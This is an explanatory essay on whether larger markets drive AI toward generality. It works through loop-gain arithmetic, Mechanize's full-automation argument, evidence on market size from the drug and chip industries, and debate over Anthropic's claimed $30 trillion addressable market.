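# Does market size per capability level create a feedback loop toward generality in AI?

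## The argument that bigger markets pull AI toward generality

Some AI products do a single job, such as reading X-rays, while others write, calculate, program and search across almost any subject. According to a common economic argument, a system that can do more kinds of work has more potential buyers, more buyers bring in more money, and the developer spends that money on a still broader system. If the argument is right, AI moves toward generality for commercial reasons, and companies that keep their systems narrow fall behind rivals that broaden theirs.

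The argument has four links:

1. A more capable system can do more kinds of work that people pay for.
2. A larger market brings the seller more revenue, or leads investors to expect more.
3. The seller and its investors put that money into development.
4. Development makes the next system more general.

A more general system can do more kinds of paid work, which completes the feedback loop. The loop stops if any step fails. A system may be able to do a job but cost more than the person who does it now. Competition may lower prices so that the gains from a large market go to customers. Revenue may go to shareholders instead of research, or the research may improve a system only at programming.

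### The basic terms

*Generality* is the number of different kinds of task one system can do well enough to be useful. A system that reads contracts and flags unusual clauses for a lawyer is less general than one that does most of an office's work, including reading contracts, reconciling invoices, drafting reports, answering customers and updating spreadsheets.

*Capability level* is the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete reliably at a stated cost. If the contract tool progressed from simple leases to merger agreements, its capability level would rise but its generality would not change. *Autonomy* is how much a system does without a person approving or carrying out the steps. A contract tool that sent amended drafts to the other side without a lawyer's review would be narrow but highly autonomous. An assistant that answers questions on any subject but cannot send an email is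 general but has little autonomy. A *general agent* is both general and autonomous.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 lawyers would each pay $2,000 a year for the contract tool, and that employers would pay the same for each of 50 million office workers to use the office system. The *total addressable market* (TAM), the yearly revenue a seller would earn if every potential customer bought its product, is $200 million for the contract tool and $100 billion for the office system. *Captured revenue* is the part of the TAM that the seller actually earns. The contract tool would earn $60 million with 30% of its market, while the office system would earn $100 million with 0.1% of its market. Much of the argument's appeal comes from this arithmetic, which leaves out what each product cost to build and how many rivals compete for the $100 billion.

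A narrow product can also run on a general model. A *foundation model* is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that many users adapt to their own purposes. The contract tool may well run on one. If so, it is a *vertical application*, a product for one industry or profession, and part of its revenue goes to the maker of the general model. A developer trains a *specialised model* for one domain or task. A company could put several specialised models behind one chat window and so sell a general product without owning a general model. The number of narrow products on sale is therefore weak evidence of whether money flows to general models.

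Writers often run generality, autonomy and capability level together. In the blog post *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joins capability level to generality by describing artificial general intelligence as a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, joins generality to autonomy. It simulates economic growth from 2025 to 2045 in two worlds. In "Tool World", AI consists of narrow, specialised systems that assist people. In "Agent World", AI agents do tasks by themselves at least as well as humans and can copy themselves. Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average (the median gap was 2.6 points), and its economy ended about 3.6 times as large. Sytsma offers these as boundary cases, not forecasts, and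 assumes that developers solve the safety problems. The result suggests a large incentive to build general agents, but the two worlds differ in breadth, autonomy and self-copying all at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from breadth. This matters to sellers because customers who pay mainly for autonomy may want only a narrow agent.

### When an incentive becomes a loop

Demand can give developers a reason to build a certain kind of AI system without creating a feedback loop. AI labs make their systems more agentic, meaning more able to act on their own, because users want it and investors are excited about it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI. A loop also requires the product to fund the next round of development, and that round to make the system more general again.

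Whether this happens depends on the *loop gain*, which is the new investment that one unit of investment brings about in the next round. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $1 billion of development opens $10 billion of addressable market, and that the developer captures a tenth of it as revenue and reinvests 60% of that in development. The gain is 10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The next round gets $600 million and the one after it $360 million. The rounds keep shrinking, but together, including the first, they come to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original investment. If the developer captured a fifth of the market instead, the gain would be 1.2 and every round would be larger than the last.

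Investors can keep the gain above 1 for years before sales do, because they invest based on the revenue they expect. The loop then lasts only as long as they keep expecting that revenue. A gain above 1 also means only that the money grows, not that the AI becomes more general, since a company could grow round after round while its system improved at only one kind of work.

Altman comes close to stating the whole loop in *Three Observations*. He claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

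The argument depends mainly on the claim about value. If intelligence follows the logarithm of spending, each equal step up costs a constant multiple of the last, say ten times as much. Investment then keeps paying off only if each step also multiplies value by about ten or more. "Super-exponential" means that this multiple keeps rising, so value eventually grows faster than cost. Altman gives a figure for falling prices, a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token (a short piece of text) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but none for rising value. His claim is also about value to society, much of which goes to users rather than sellers.

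Altman ties the loop to hardware in two later posts. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he writes that economic value has started "a flywheel of compounding infrastructure buildout", and in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) that more computing power is "the literal key to increasing revenue". Revenue and computing power may well increase each other, but it is a further claim that more computing power makes AI more general.

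### Mechanize's case for full automation

The bluntest version of the argument comes from Mechanize, a San Francisco startup. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said the company's purpose was to enable "the full automation of the economy". They measured the market by total wages, which they put at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. The founders bet that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center". They thought this value was out of reach in April 2025 because models were unreliable, handled long contexts poorly, struggled with agency and multimodality (working with images and other material besides text), and could not carry out long plans. Most of these are shortfalls in capability level and autonomy rather than breadth.

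A wage bill is what employers now spend on the work, which is also different from the addressable market. An AI seller would normally have to charge less than the wage to win the job, and perhaps far less once rivals offered the same service.

Erdil and Barnett made the economic case earlier, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Their rule is to automate whatever the economy spends the most on. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on labour in explicit R&D. Private R&D accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of the 1.9% annual labour productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and much of its benefit goes to firms other than the one that paid for it. An AI lab should therefore earn more from a system that browses, operates commercial software and does standard office tasks than from a brilliant but narrow assistant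 for biologists.

They also make a point about jobs that supports generality more strongly than market size does. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks, and for only one of the five most important. The rest require things like handling samples, operating equipment and directing studies. Because a job combines different kinds of tasks, even a system built for a single occupation needs considerable range to replace the worker. A narrow tool is enough if it only has to help the worker, who can do the tasks it handles poorly.

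Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil therefore need to show that replacing people beats helping them, which they argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). In their example, a company can give a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, or it can build a humanoid robot that cleans the room alone. Better equipment still leaves a person in every room, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. They extend this argument to virtually every job and conclude that full substitutes will in the long run be "far more competitive, making their creation inevitable".

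This is a strong argument for autonomy but a weaker one for generality, because a robot that can only clean rooms removes the human bottleneck just as well as one that can also cook. The case for generality also requires that one design for many jobs costs less than a separate design for each. Economists call the savings from producing several things together instead of separately *economies of scope*.

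Barnett and colleagues base the word "inevitable" on history. Inventors have often reached the same result independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did with aluminium smelting in 1886, and Barnett and colleagues infer that technologies arrive once their prerequisites exist, whatever people choose. They address two counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. Countries could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity did the same job for nearly the same price. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is little evidence that a technology can be stopped. Calling automation inevitable did not imply that it would come soon. Nine days after the founding announcement, Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median estimate of about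 20 years until remote work is fully automated.

Mechanize's founders had a stake in the prediction. Their company sells leading AI labs reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives grades that steer its training. The essay on inevitability ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In August 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion to improve its AI's coding. Google had completed a deal for the company's talent by September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which also drew on Business Insider.

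The argument may still be right, and Google's interest suggests that a well-funded buyer shares part of the belief. But Mechanize's stated focus was software engineering, and Google wanted coding, so the founders were selling training for one occupation even though they had pitched a market as large as the whole world's wages.

### Rival expectations

Some developers expect specialised models to beat general ones on price. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) presents a model for professional work in finance, law, consulting and operations. On the company's internal test suite, the model cost $0.13 a task. It outscored Claude Fable 5, which cost $8.19 a task, and came within three points of GPT-6 Sol, which cost $1.26. The roughly tenfold price difference from GPT-6 Sol would matter to a buyer with thousands of routine documents. But the model is not a clear example of a specialist.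 Paper Instruments started from GLM-5.3 Flash, an open general model, and its own training added 4.1 points on average across six benchmarks. The model also serves four professions, so it is specialised only relative to models meant for everybody.

Adoption may be the bottleneck instead. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Even if the room-cleaning robot can do the job, it has no market while a person does it for less. The figure does not apply to office work, because software is much cheaper to copy than a robot, but office work has a different obstacle. According to the *'tech economics' directory* on the writer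 Gwern's website, existing firms are built around humans and have to redesign their processes before automation pays.

Others think that policy and deliberate choice can change the direction. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago rejects total technological determinism and argues that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others. Barnett and colleagues allow for this more than their title suggests. In their account of nuclear power, a society can restrain a technology that has close substitutes at a similar price. A *deliberately limited system*, whose maker restricts its domain, autonomy or knowledge although a less restricted one was possible, might be such a substitute for a general agent. The dispute over inevitability largely depends on the empirical question of how close such a system comes to a general agent in usefulness and cost.

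### What each link would have to show

New AI abilities open markets only if they lead customers to buy new kinds of work. For example, customers who paid for help with programming last year would have to start paying for bookkeeping this year, at a total cost, including supervision and corrections, lower than what they spend on bookkeeping now. High scores on bookkeeping tests would not be enough.

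Larger markets would bring in more money only if sellers of general systems earned more as the range of paid uses widened, and kept earning more after competitors cut their prices. If almost all the revenue came from one or two uses, that would be evidence that those uses are valuable, not that breadth is. Where the revenue is still only expected, investors would have to pay more for a company because its systems are broad, not just because they are good at something lucrative.

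If that money funds development, company accounts should show sales revenue and new capital going into research and training, beyond the cost of serving existing customers. A feedback loop also requires later investment to depend on earlier commercial results, which it doesn't if a rich parent company would have spent the same sum anyway.

The link from development to generality is the hardest to observe because developers have changed how they improve their systems. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that breadth arrived unintentionally between 2019 and 2023, when developers trained on broad internet data and models improved across the board. Since then, improvement has come from carefully sourced data and reinforcement-learning environments for tasks that developers choose, and the essay predicts that talent will drift toward tasks that speed up AI research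 itself. The evidence to look for is whether skills transfer between tasks. If training on software also makes a model better at bookkeeping, a developer gets generality as a by-product of pursuing the best-paid work. Otherwise, the developer has to pay for each kind of work separately, and will do so only where that work's own market covers the cost.

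## When a larger market favours a general technology

Whether the loop gain exceeds 1 depends on how much new work each improvement opens to the seller and on what the improvement costs. Let a system's *task coverage* be the percentage of all paid work that it can do at a useful standard. Then:

loop gain = (share of revenue reinvested × share of market captured × market value opened by one more point of coverage) ÷ cost of that point

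Suppose that one more point of coverage opens $300 billion of work a year and that the seller captures 3% of it, or $9 billion. The share is small because rivals win some of the work and the seller has to charge less than the work costs now. For example, a seller that did 15% of the work at a fifth of its present cost would capture 3%. If the seller reinvests half of its revenue in development, it spends $4.5 billion. The gain is 1.5 if the next point costs $3 billion and 0.5 if it costs $9 billion.

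The market is equally large in both cases, so a large market cannot keep the loop growing if development costs rise fast enough. Suppose the first point costs $3 billion and each later point costs 20% more than the last. The gain falls from 1.5 at the first point to 1.25, 1.04 and then 0.87 at the fourth, even though the fourth point opens as much work as the first.

These figures count only one year's revenue, but a company can usually keep selling a system's work the next year. If the $9 billion point brought in the same revenue for three years, $13.5 billion would go back into development, and the gain would be 1.5 instead of 0.5. But if a rival matched the system after six months and took its customers, the seller would not earn even one full year's revenue. The assumption that half of revenue is reinvested is also generous, because the company must first pay for the computers that serve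 its customers.

### Going broad or going deep

Even with a gain above 1, a developer can spend the money on improving work its system already does. Suppose it could spend $3 billion either on teaching the system bookkeeping, a new skill, or on making it more reliable at programming, which the developer already sells. Bookkeeping would bring in $9 billion a year, as in the example above. Better programming would bring in an extra $15 billion a year, because existing customers would hand over larger projects and pay more for them. With half of revenue reinvested, the gain is 1.5 for bookkeeping and 2.5 for programming. Either choice would keep the loop growing, but the developer would earn more by improving programming than by making the system more general.

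The loop favours generality only if new kinds of work bring in more revenue per dollar of development than further progress in a domain the system already serves. This comparison depends on the size of each market, the share the seller can capture and the cost of the improvement. The share of revenue reinvested does not affect it, since the same company would reinvest either way.

A company that could raise unlimited money would fund both projects, since both return more than they cost. But computing power, experienced researchers and managers' time are scarce, so the projects compete. Their ranking can also change as spending grows. The first $3 billion spent on programming fixes the most common failures, and the next $3 billion may bring in only $7 billion. At that point bookkeeping becomes the better choice, even though its market has not grown. A developer that specialises this year may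 therefore broaden later, so its current spending would be a poor guide to its direction.

Even then the developer could train a separate model for bookkeeping, unless economies of scope make it cheaper to extend the general system.

### What happens when drug markets grow

Economists have studied the effect of market size on innovation in the drug industry, where regulators record every new product. The main difficulty is that a large market attracts research, but a good drug also creates a large market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, separated the two effects by using changes in the American population. As the baby-boom generation aged, the market shrank for drugs used mostly by young people and grew for those used mostly by the middle-aged. These changes were unrelated to progress in drug research.

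Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys from 1996 to 1998 to estimate the share of income each age group spent on each category. They held those shares constant and let only the size and income of the age groups change to calculate a potential market for each category in each five-year period. They compared these markets with the drugs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1970 and 2000. The approvals included 2,203 non-generic drugs, of which 442 contained an active ingredient new to the United States.

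When a category's potential market grew by 1%, about 4% more non-generic drugs entered it. Actual use of the drugs also rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in the potential market, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to the actual market. The drugs arrived at about the time the market grew or up to five years before. Because drugs take 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, Acemoglu and Linn infer that research responded to expected demand 10 to 20 years in advance.

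The estimate is somewhat fragile. Acemoglu and Linn gave more weight to categories with more spending. When they weighted all categories equally, the response of non-generic drugs fell from 3.8% to 1.8% and was no longer statistically significant. It fell to 1.7% when they left out antibiotics.

In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) found a much weaker response. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, counted only new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient), and measured market size by a drug's expected lifetime revenue. To isolate the effect of demand on innovation, they used only the differences in revenue predicted by population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases. Their preferred elasticity is 0.23, so a market with 10% more revenue gets about 2.3% more new drugs. On average, one more drug required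 $2.5 billion of extra revenue.

Acemoglu and Linn's figure of 4 refers to the potential market and corresponds to about 1 for the actual market, so the gap between their result and 0.23 is smaller than it first appears, though still large. If a market's revenue doubles, the number of new drugs also doubles at an elasticity of 1, but rises by only about 17% at 0.23. Dubois and colleagues put most earlier estimates for new drugs at around 0.5. They suggest that studies of the United States alone may differ from theirs because profit margins are higher there. There is good evidence that larger markets attract more innovation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

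Dubois and colleagues explain an elasticity below 1 with a model in which patients differ in which drug suits them best. If every drug costs the same to develop, the number of drugs grows with the square root of the number of potential patients. Four times as many patients support only twice as many drugs, because the additional drugs compete and push prices down. Total revenue also doubles, so revenue per drug stays the same and still covers the cost of development. If the number of new drugs grows more slowly than revenue, as it does in the data, the cost of developing a drug must be rising as the market grows. Companies may be spending more to make each drug better, or they may have used up the easy ideas. In the loop-gain formula, a larger market then raises both the value of the next improvement and its cost.

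Acemoglu and Linn's design also limits their result as evidence about a feedback loop. They excluded any market growth caused by better drugs, so they tested only the link from market to development. They also note that their estimate measures how research divides among drug categories. When they dropped the controls for changes over time that affected all categories, the response of non-generic drugs to a 1% larger market fell to about 0.2%. They caution that other changes over the period account for part of that drop. Still, a growing market may draw research away from other drugs more than it increases research overall. Likewise, the size of the programming market could determine whether an AI lab works on programming or bookkeeping without much affecting its total spending.

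Most importantly, the extra drugs were for the market that had grown. Companies responded to an ageing population by developing more medicines for the conditions of middle age. No company developed one medicine to treat all of heart disease, infections and depression.

In the drug industry, the closest thing to a general technology is the basic science behind many different drugs, and the effect of demand on that science is hard to find. Medicare Part D, a subsidised insurance programme, greatly increased elderly Americans' demand for prescription drugs. Dubois and colleagues cite a study by Blume-Kohout and Sood in which every 1% of market growth from the programme brought 2.8% more early-stage clinical trials. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, looked for a similar response in biomedical research and found no causal effect in the decade after the programme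 began. Public agencies and universities do much of that research, and they don't depend on drug sales as companies do. AI labs sell what they build, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that demand for products can grow a great deal without changing the research they all draw on.

### Many uses or large uses

Whether a larger market favours a general technology depends on how demand is spread across uses. Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998), in *The Division of Inventive Labor and the Extent of the Market*, distinguish two ways a market can be large. Demand is *broad* when buyers are spread fairly evenly over many different uses, and *deep* when most of them are in a few large ones. Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019), in *Specializing in Generality*, describe the trade-off a supplier faces. A more general technology reaches more uses but fits each one less well, so the supplier earns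 less from each. The supplier therefore gains more from the extra reach when demand is broad, and loses more from the poorer fit when demand is deep.

Suppose a general laser design costs $100 million to develop and a dedicated design for one use costs $20 million (these figures are invented). The general laser suits no use perfectly, and adapting it costs 10% of what buyers spend on lasers. The table shows the total cost of development and adaptation for four markets.

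| Market | Total spending on lasers | Cost with one general design | Cost with dedicated designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 uses of $50 million each | $500 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| 20 uses of $50 million each | $1 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| 10 uses of $100 million each | $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| 2 uses of $500 million each | $1 billion | $200 million | $40 million |

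Whether a market favours a general or a dedicated supplier depends on how many uses it contains, not only on its total size. In the $500 million market, which has ten uses, the general design is $50 million cheaper. If the market doubles because ten new uses appear, this advantage grows to $200 million. If it doubles because the ten existing uses become twice as large, the advantage disappears. If a $1 billion market consists of two uses, dedicated designs are $160 million cheaper.

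Actual products follow a similar pattern. Stainless steel goes into household hardware, surgical instruments, cars and buildings, while maraging steel goes mainly into aerospace. Conti and colleagues note that the steelmaker Acerinox has invested only in stainless steel, the more general of the two. They tested the argument on American laser firms from 1993 to 2001, when several states passed safety regulations that raised the cost of selling complete laser systems. Some firms could respond by selling lasers as components for other companies to build into their systems. Firms that faced broader demand and firms that had never sold complete systems were more likely both to sell components and to invest in lasers with more applications.

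Gambardella and Giarratana (2013), in *General technological capabilities, product market fragmentation, and markets for technology*, found related evidence among 87 firms with software-security patents. Firms were more likely to license their technology when it was general and the markets for finished products were fragmented. Both studies concern companies that can sell a technology without making the final product, as AI developers do when they sell access to a foundation model.

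Mechanize measures the market by total wages, which leaves out how demand is distributed. Demand for programming seems deep, because a great many buyers want much the same kind of work. It can fund a specialized system if such a system does the job better or more cheaply. Thousands of small occupations and odd office tasks could not each repay the cost of their own model, so a general one may be the only AI they get. On this reasoning, the breadth of the economy favours general AI, but specialized systems have their best chance in the most profitable individual uses. Even there, a specialized system that replaced whole workers would need the range of abilities that Erdil and Barnett describe.

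### How chip sales paid for better chips

Bresnahan and Gambardella's argument concerns which kind of technology a market favours at a given time. The feedback loop also requires a general technology to keep improving as it sells. Economists call a technology that does this a *general-purpose technology*. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) introduced the idea in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, with steam engines, electric motors and computers in mind. By their definition, many industries use the technology, it has a lot of room for technical improvement, and each improvement makes those industries' research more productive. When chips get faster, for example, programs that were too slow before become worth writing, and those programs give people a reason to buy more chips.

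Bresnahan and Trajtenberg did not expect markets to exploit such technologies fully. They argued that if the supplier and its customers deal only through ordinary sales, both will innovate "too little, too late". A supplier that captures 3% of the value it creates, as in the hypothetical example, has little reason to spend $10 billion on a point of coverage that opens $300 billion of work but earns it only $9 billion a year. The loop can therefore stall even when further progress would be well worth its cost to society.

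Computer chips are the best-documented case of the loop working and then reversing. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes both phases. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel built a universal processor, the 4004, rather than a single-purpose chip, so customers could adapt it to other uses by changing the software. Sales of universal chips then paid for better ones, which attracted new customers. Personal computer sales grew by an average of 9% a year between 2000 and 2010, and Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories over roughly a decade. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times faster between 1971 and 2016.

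During much of this period a specialised chip could be many times faster at its own job and still be a bad purchase. A buyer who paid extra for one would soon see cheaper universal chips catch up. Thompson and Spanuth turn this into a break-even condition. The specialised chip is the better choice if

P<sub>s</sub>/P<sub>u</sub> ≥ (e<sup>rT</sup> − 1)/(rT), where r = ln(1 + λ)

Here P<sub>s</sub>/P<sub>u</sub> is how many times faster the specialised chip is at the start, and λ is the yearly improvement of universal chips. T is the number of years a buyer could keep using universal chips, replaced every four years, for the price of one specialised chip. The right-hand side is the average speed of those universal chips over the T years, relative to the first one, and the specialised chip has to be faster than that average.

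The number of chips sold affects the comparison through T. With older manufacturing technology, designing a specialised chip and preparing it for production cost about $30 million, and making each one cost about $50. A universal chip cost about $100, made up of $50 for manufacturing and about $50 for its share of development. If a company orders 167,000 specialised chips, development adds $180 to the cost of each, for a total of $230. That would buy 2.3 universal chips, which would last about nine years. If universal chips improve by 48% a year, their average speed over those nine years is about ten times their starting speed, so a specialised chip that starts out ten times faster just breaks even.

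Universal chips did improve by 48% a year in performance per dollar from 2000 to 2004, according to US government statistics. From 2008 to 2013 they improved by only 8% a year. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many specialised chips a buyer would need to break even at each rate:

| Initial speed advantage | Universal chips improve 48% a year | Universal chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
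| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The direction of the change is convincing, but the volumes in the right-hand column are probably too low. At 27,000 chips, each specialised chip costs about $1,160, as much as a 46-year supply of universal chips. The formula assumes that the buyer keeps using the specialised chip for all 46 years. A company that replaced its hardware after ten years would need to buy many more specialised chips to save money.

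The table also leaves out the cost of rewriting software. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 a line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million, and rewriting the roughly 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. This expense keeps some users on universal chips. It also discourages those who have switched from coming back, even if universal chips start improving quickly again.

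The first companies to leave general-purpose chips were those with enough demand for one kind of computing. In 2013 Google estimated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity. It designed a chip that could run only neural networks, the type of program behind voice search. Experts put the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed a performance gain equal to seven years of normal progress in chips. This is an example of Bresnahan and Gambardella's deep demand, because a single buyer was large enough to pay for its own design.

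When such buyers leave, they take away revenue that would have paid for the next universal chip. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the loop then runs backwards, as slower improvement drives customers away and makes the next improvement harder to finance. The cost of building a leading-edge factory and developing its manufacturing process grew by about 13% a year, while the chip market grew by about 5%. In the loop-gain formula, this means the cost of the next step was growing faster than the revenue available to pay for it. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016.

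The market for universal chips was large when this happened, with more than two billion personal computers in use. But from about 2005, physical limits meant that chipmakers could no longer make processors run much faster just by shrinking their parts. The timing suggests that market size sustained the general product only as long as engineers could still use the money to improve it rapidly.

Thompson and Spanuth support this with the example of a general-purpose electric motor that gave way to specialised ones, even though every home was a potential customer. In the 1910s a motor made up a large part of the price of a household appliance, and the Hamilton-Beach company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several hand-operated machines. But powerful motors stayed expensive, so no single motor suited both a fan and a blender. Manufacturers instead built a different motor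 into each appliance, and a modern blender's motor is about 350 times as powerful as a small hand-held fan's.

### Where AI differs from chips

The 4004 could already switch from one kind of calculation to another with a change of software, so later sales did not make chips universal. Customers paid for faster and cheaper chips, which made more uses affordable. An AI developer, by contrast, also has to pay for generality. A model that programs well may be bad at accounting, and making it faster or cheaper will not change that. The history of chips is therefore good evidence that a broad market can finance decades of improvement in a general product, but much weaker evidence that the money makes a product more general.

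Generality may also sacrifice less performance in AI than in hardware. A chip has limited space, and universal processors use much of it for memory that helps with unpredictable calculations, which leaves less for doing thousands of simple calculations at once. Thompson and Spanuth compare a standard processor with a graphics chip that runs at about a third of the speed but does roughly 100 times as many calculations in parallel. Models have limits too. A large one costs more to run than a small one, so a buyer with a simple task may be paying for abilities it never uses. But whereas chip space used for one calculation is lost to others, training a model on one task can make it better at another. Whether a general model has to fit each task less well than a specialised one depends on how often this happens.

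The layer of technology also matters. During the rise of neural networks, hardware became more specialised while the software running on it became useful for more things. Graphics chips, which Thompson and Spanuth count as specialised, made that rise possible. In 2012 a neural network running on graphics chips cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest to 16.4%, from 25.8% for the previous year's winner. Neural networks then spread to speech and translation. A move toward specialised products in one part of the AI industry therefore would not show that the foundation models underneath were becoming narrower.

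The speed of AI improvement seems at first to favour general models even more strongly than it favoured universal chips. If the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, as Altman claims, then by Thompson and Spanuth's formula a specialised model that starts with a tenfold advantage in performance per dollar would have to recover its extra cost within about 19 months. The equivalent period for chips was about nine years when universal processors were improving by 48% a year.

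That calculation applies only to a specialised model whose performance stays fixed, as a chip's does after manufacture. A company can also build a specialised model by training a general one further, which is how Paper Instruments made Ultramarine from an open model. The company then benefits from everything that went into the general model, and can repeat the further training on a better one when it comes out. Rapid progress in general models therefore helps a company like Paper Instruments, though it seriously threatens a specialist that trains from scratch.

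## How the addressable market changes as capability rises

The loop-gain formula takes as given the market value of one more point of task coverage, which is $300 billion in the example. Sellers have to estimate this value, and their estimate depends mostly on whether they start from what companies spend on software or on labor.

### From software budgets to wages

One way to estimate the market for AI models is to treat them as software and count what businesses already spend on software. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who counts 300 million businesses outside China that spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software, or about $5,000 each. This total hardly changes when models improve. A model that becomes able to do bookkeeping may take sales from the makers of accounting software, but the estimate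 already includes that spending.

The alternative is to start from wages, multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by their pay and by the share of their work that a model could do. If a million bookkeepers earn $50,000 a year each and a model can do 60% of their work, bookkeeping adds $30 billion to the market. A model that can do 80% of the work raises this to $40 billion, and one that can also do payroll adds part of the payroll clerks' wages. These estimates grow with every task a model learns, which is why they suit the argument for generality so well.

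In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors in its initial public offering that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion a year. The estimate covers all the work that AI models could complete, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). It is about 20 times Bajarin's figure for software and half of the $60 trillion that Mechanize gives for wages worldwide.

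Other companies have made similar claims before selling shares. SpaceX put its market at $28.5 trillion. Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by counting the value of all travel in personal cars and on public transport. Uber's figure has a weakness that also applies to AI market estimates. Many people drive themselves because it costs less than hiring a driver, so Uber could win those trips only at a much lower price and would earn much less revenue from them.

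The investment writer Fred Hickey called Anthropic's $30 trillion estimate of its addressable market absurd because the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*. His comparison is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic sells worldwide, and world output is about $120 trillion. Still, the estimate implies that AI could do work worth a quarter of everything the world produces. Dina compares it with the $2.4 trillion that 191 listed American technology companies took in last year. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which is about 0.2% of the estimate when annualised.

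Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist whom Nolan interviewed, accepts the logic of counting wages when a model replaces work from end to end. But he expects professional investors to treat the total as a mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts, current markets and planned products. They will focus more on Anthropic's reported ambition of nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of the $30 trillion. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) read the company's filing and still saw signs of a bubble, largely because of how much Anthropic has committed to spend. Their objection would hold even in a $30 trillion market, where a company can still go broke.

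The $30 trillion figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal two months before Anthropic filed for its IPO. Regulators would not be vouching for such a number even if it were printed in a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

### Why one missing task can block a sale

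The bookkeeping estimate assumes an employer can buy 60% of a bookkeeper's work. Employers usually want finished accounts, and a system that does most of the tasks well may still not produce them.

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and the result is usable only if all ten are right. If a system gets each task right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole job right 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). At 99% per task, it gets the whole job right 90% of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup>).

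In a hypothetical market, a person charges $100 for the job, the system costs $5, and checking its work costs $20. Whenever the check finds a mistake, a person does the whole job again for $100.

| Reliability per task | Whole job right | Average cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | $114 |
| 90% | 35% | $90 |
| 99% | 90% | $35 |
| 99.9% | 99% | $26 |

Below about 87% reliability per task, the system costs more than the person, so the job adds nothing to the market. The buyer saves $10 at 90% reliability and $65 at 99%. An estimate that credits the seller with 80% of the wages at 80% reliability is therefore much too high.

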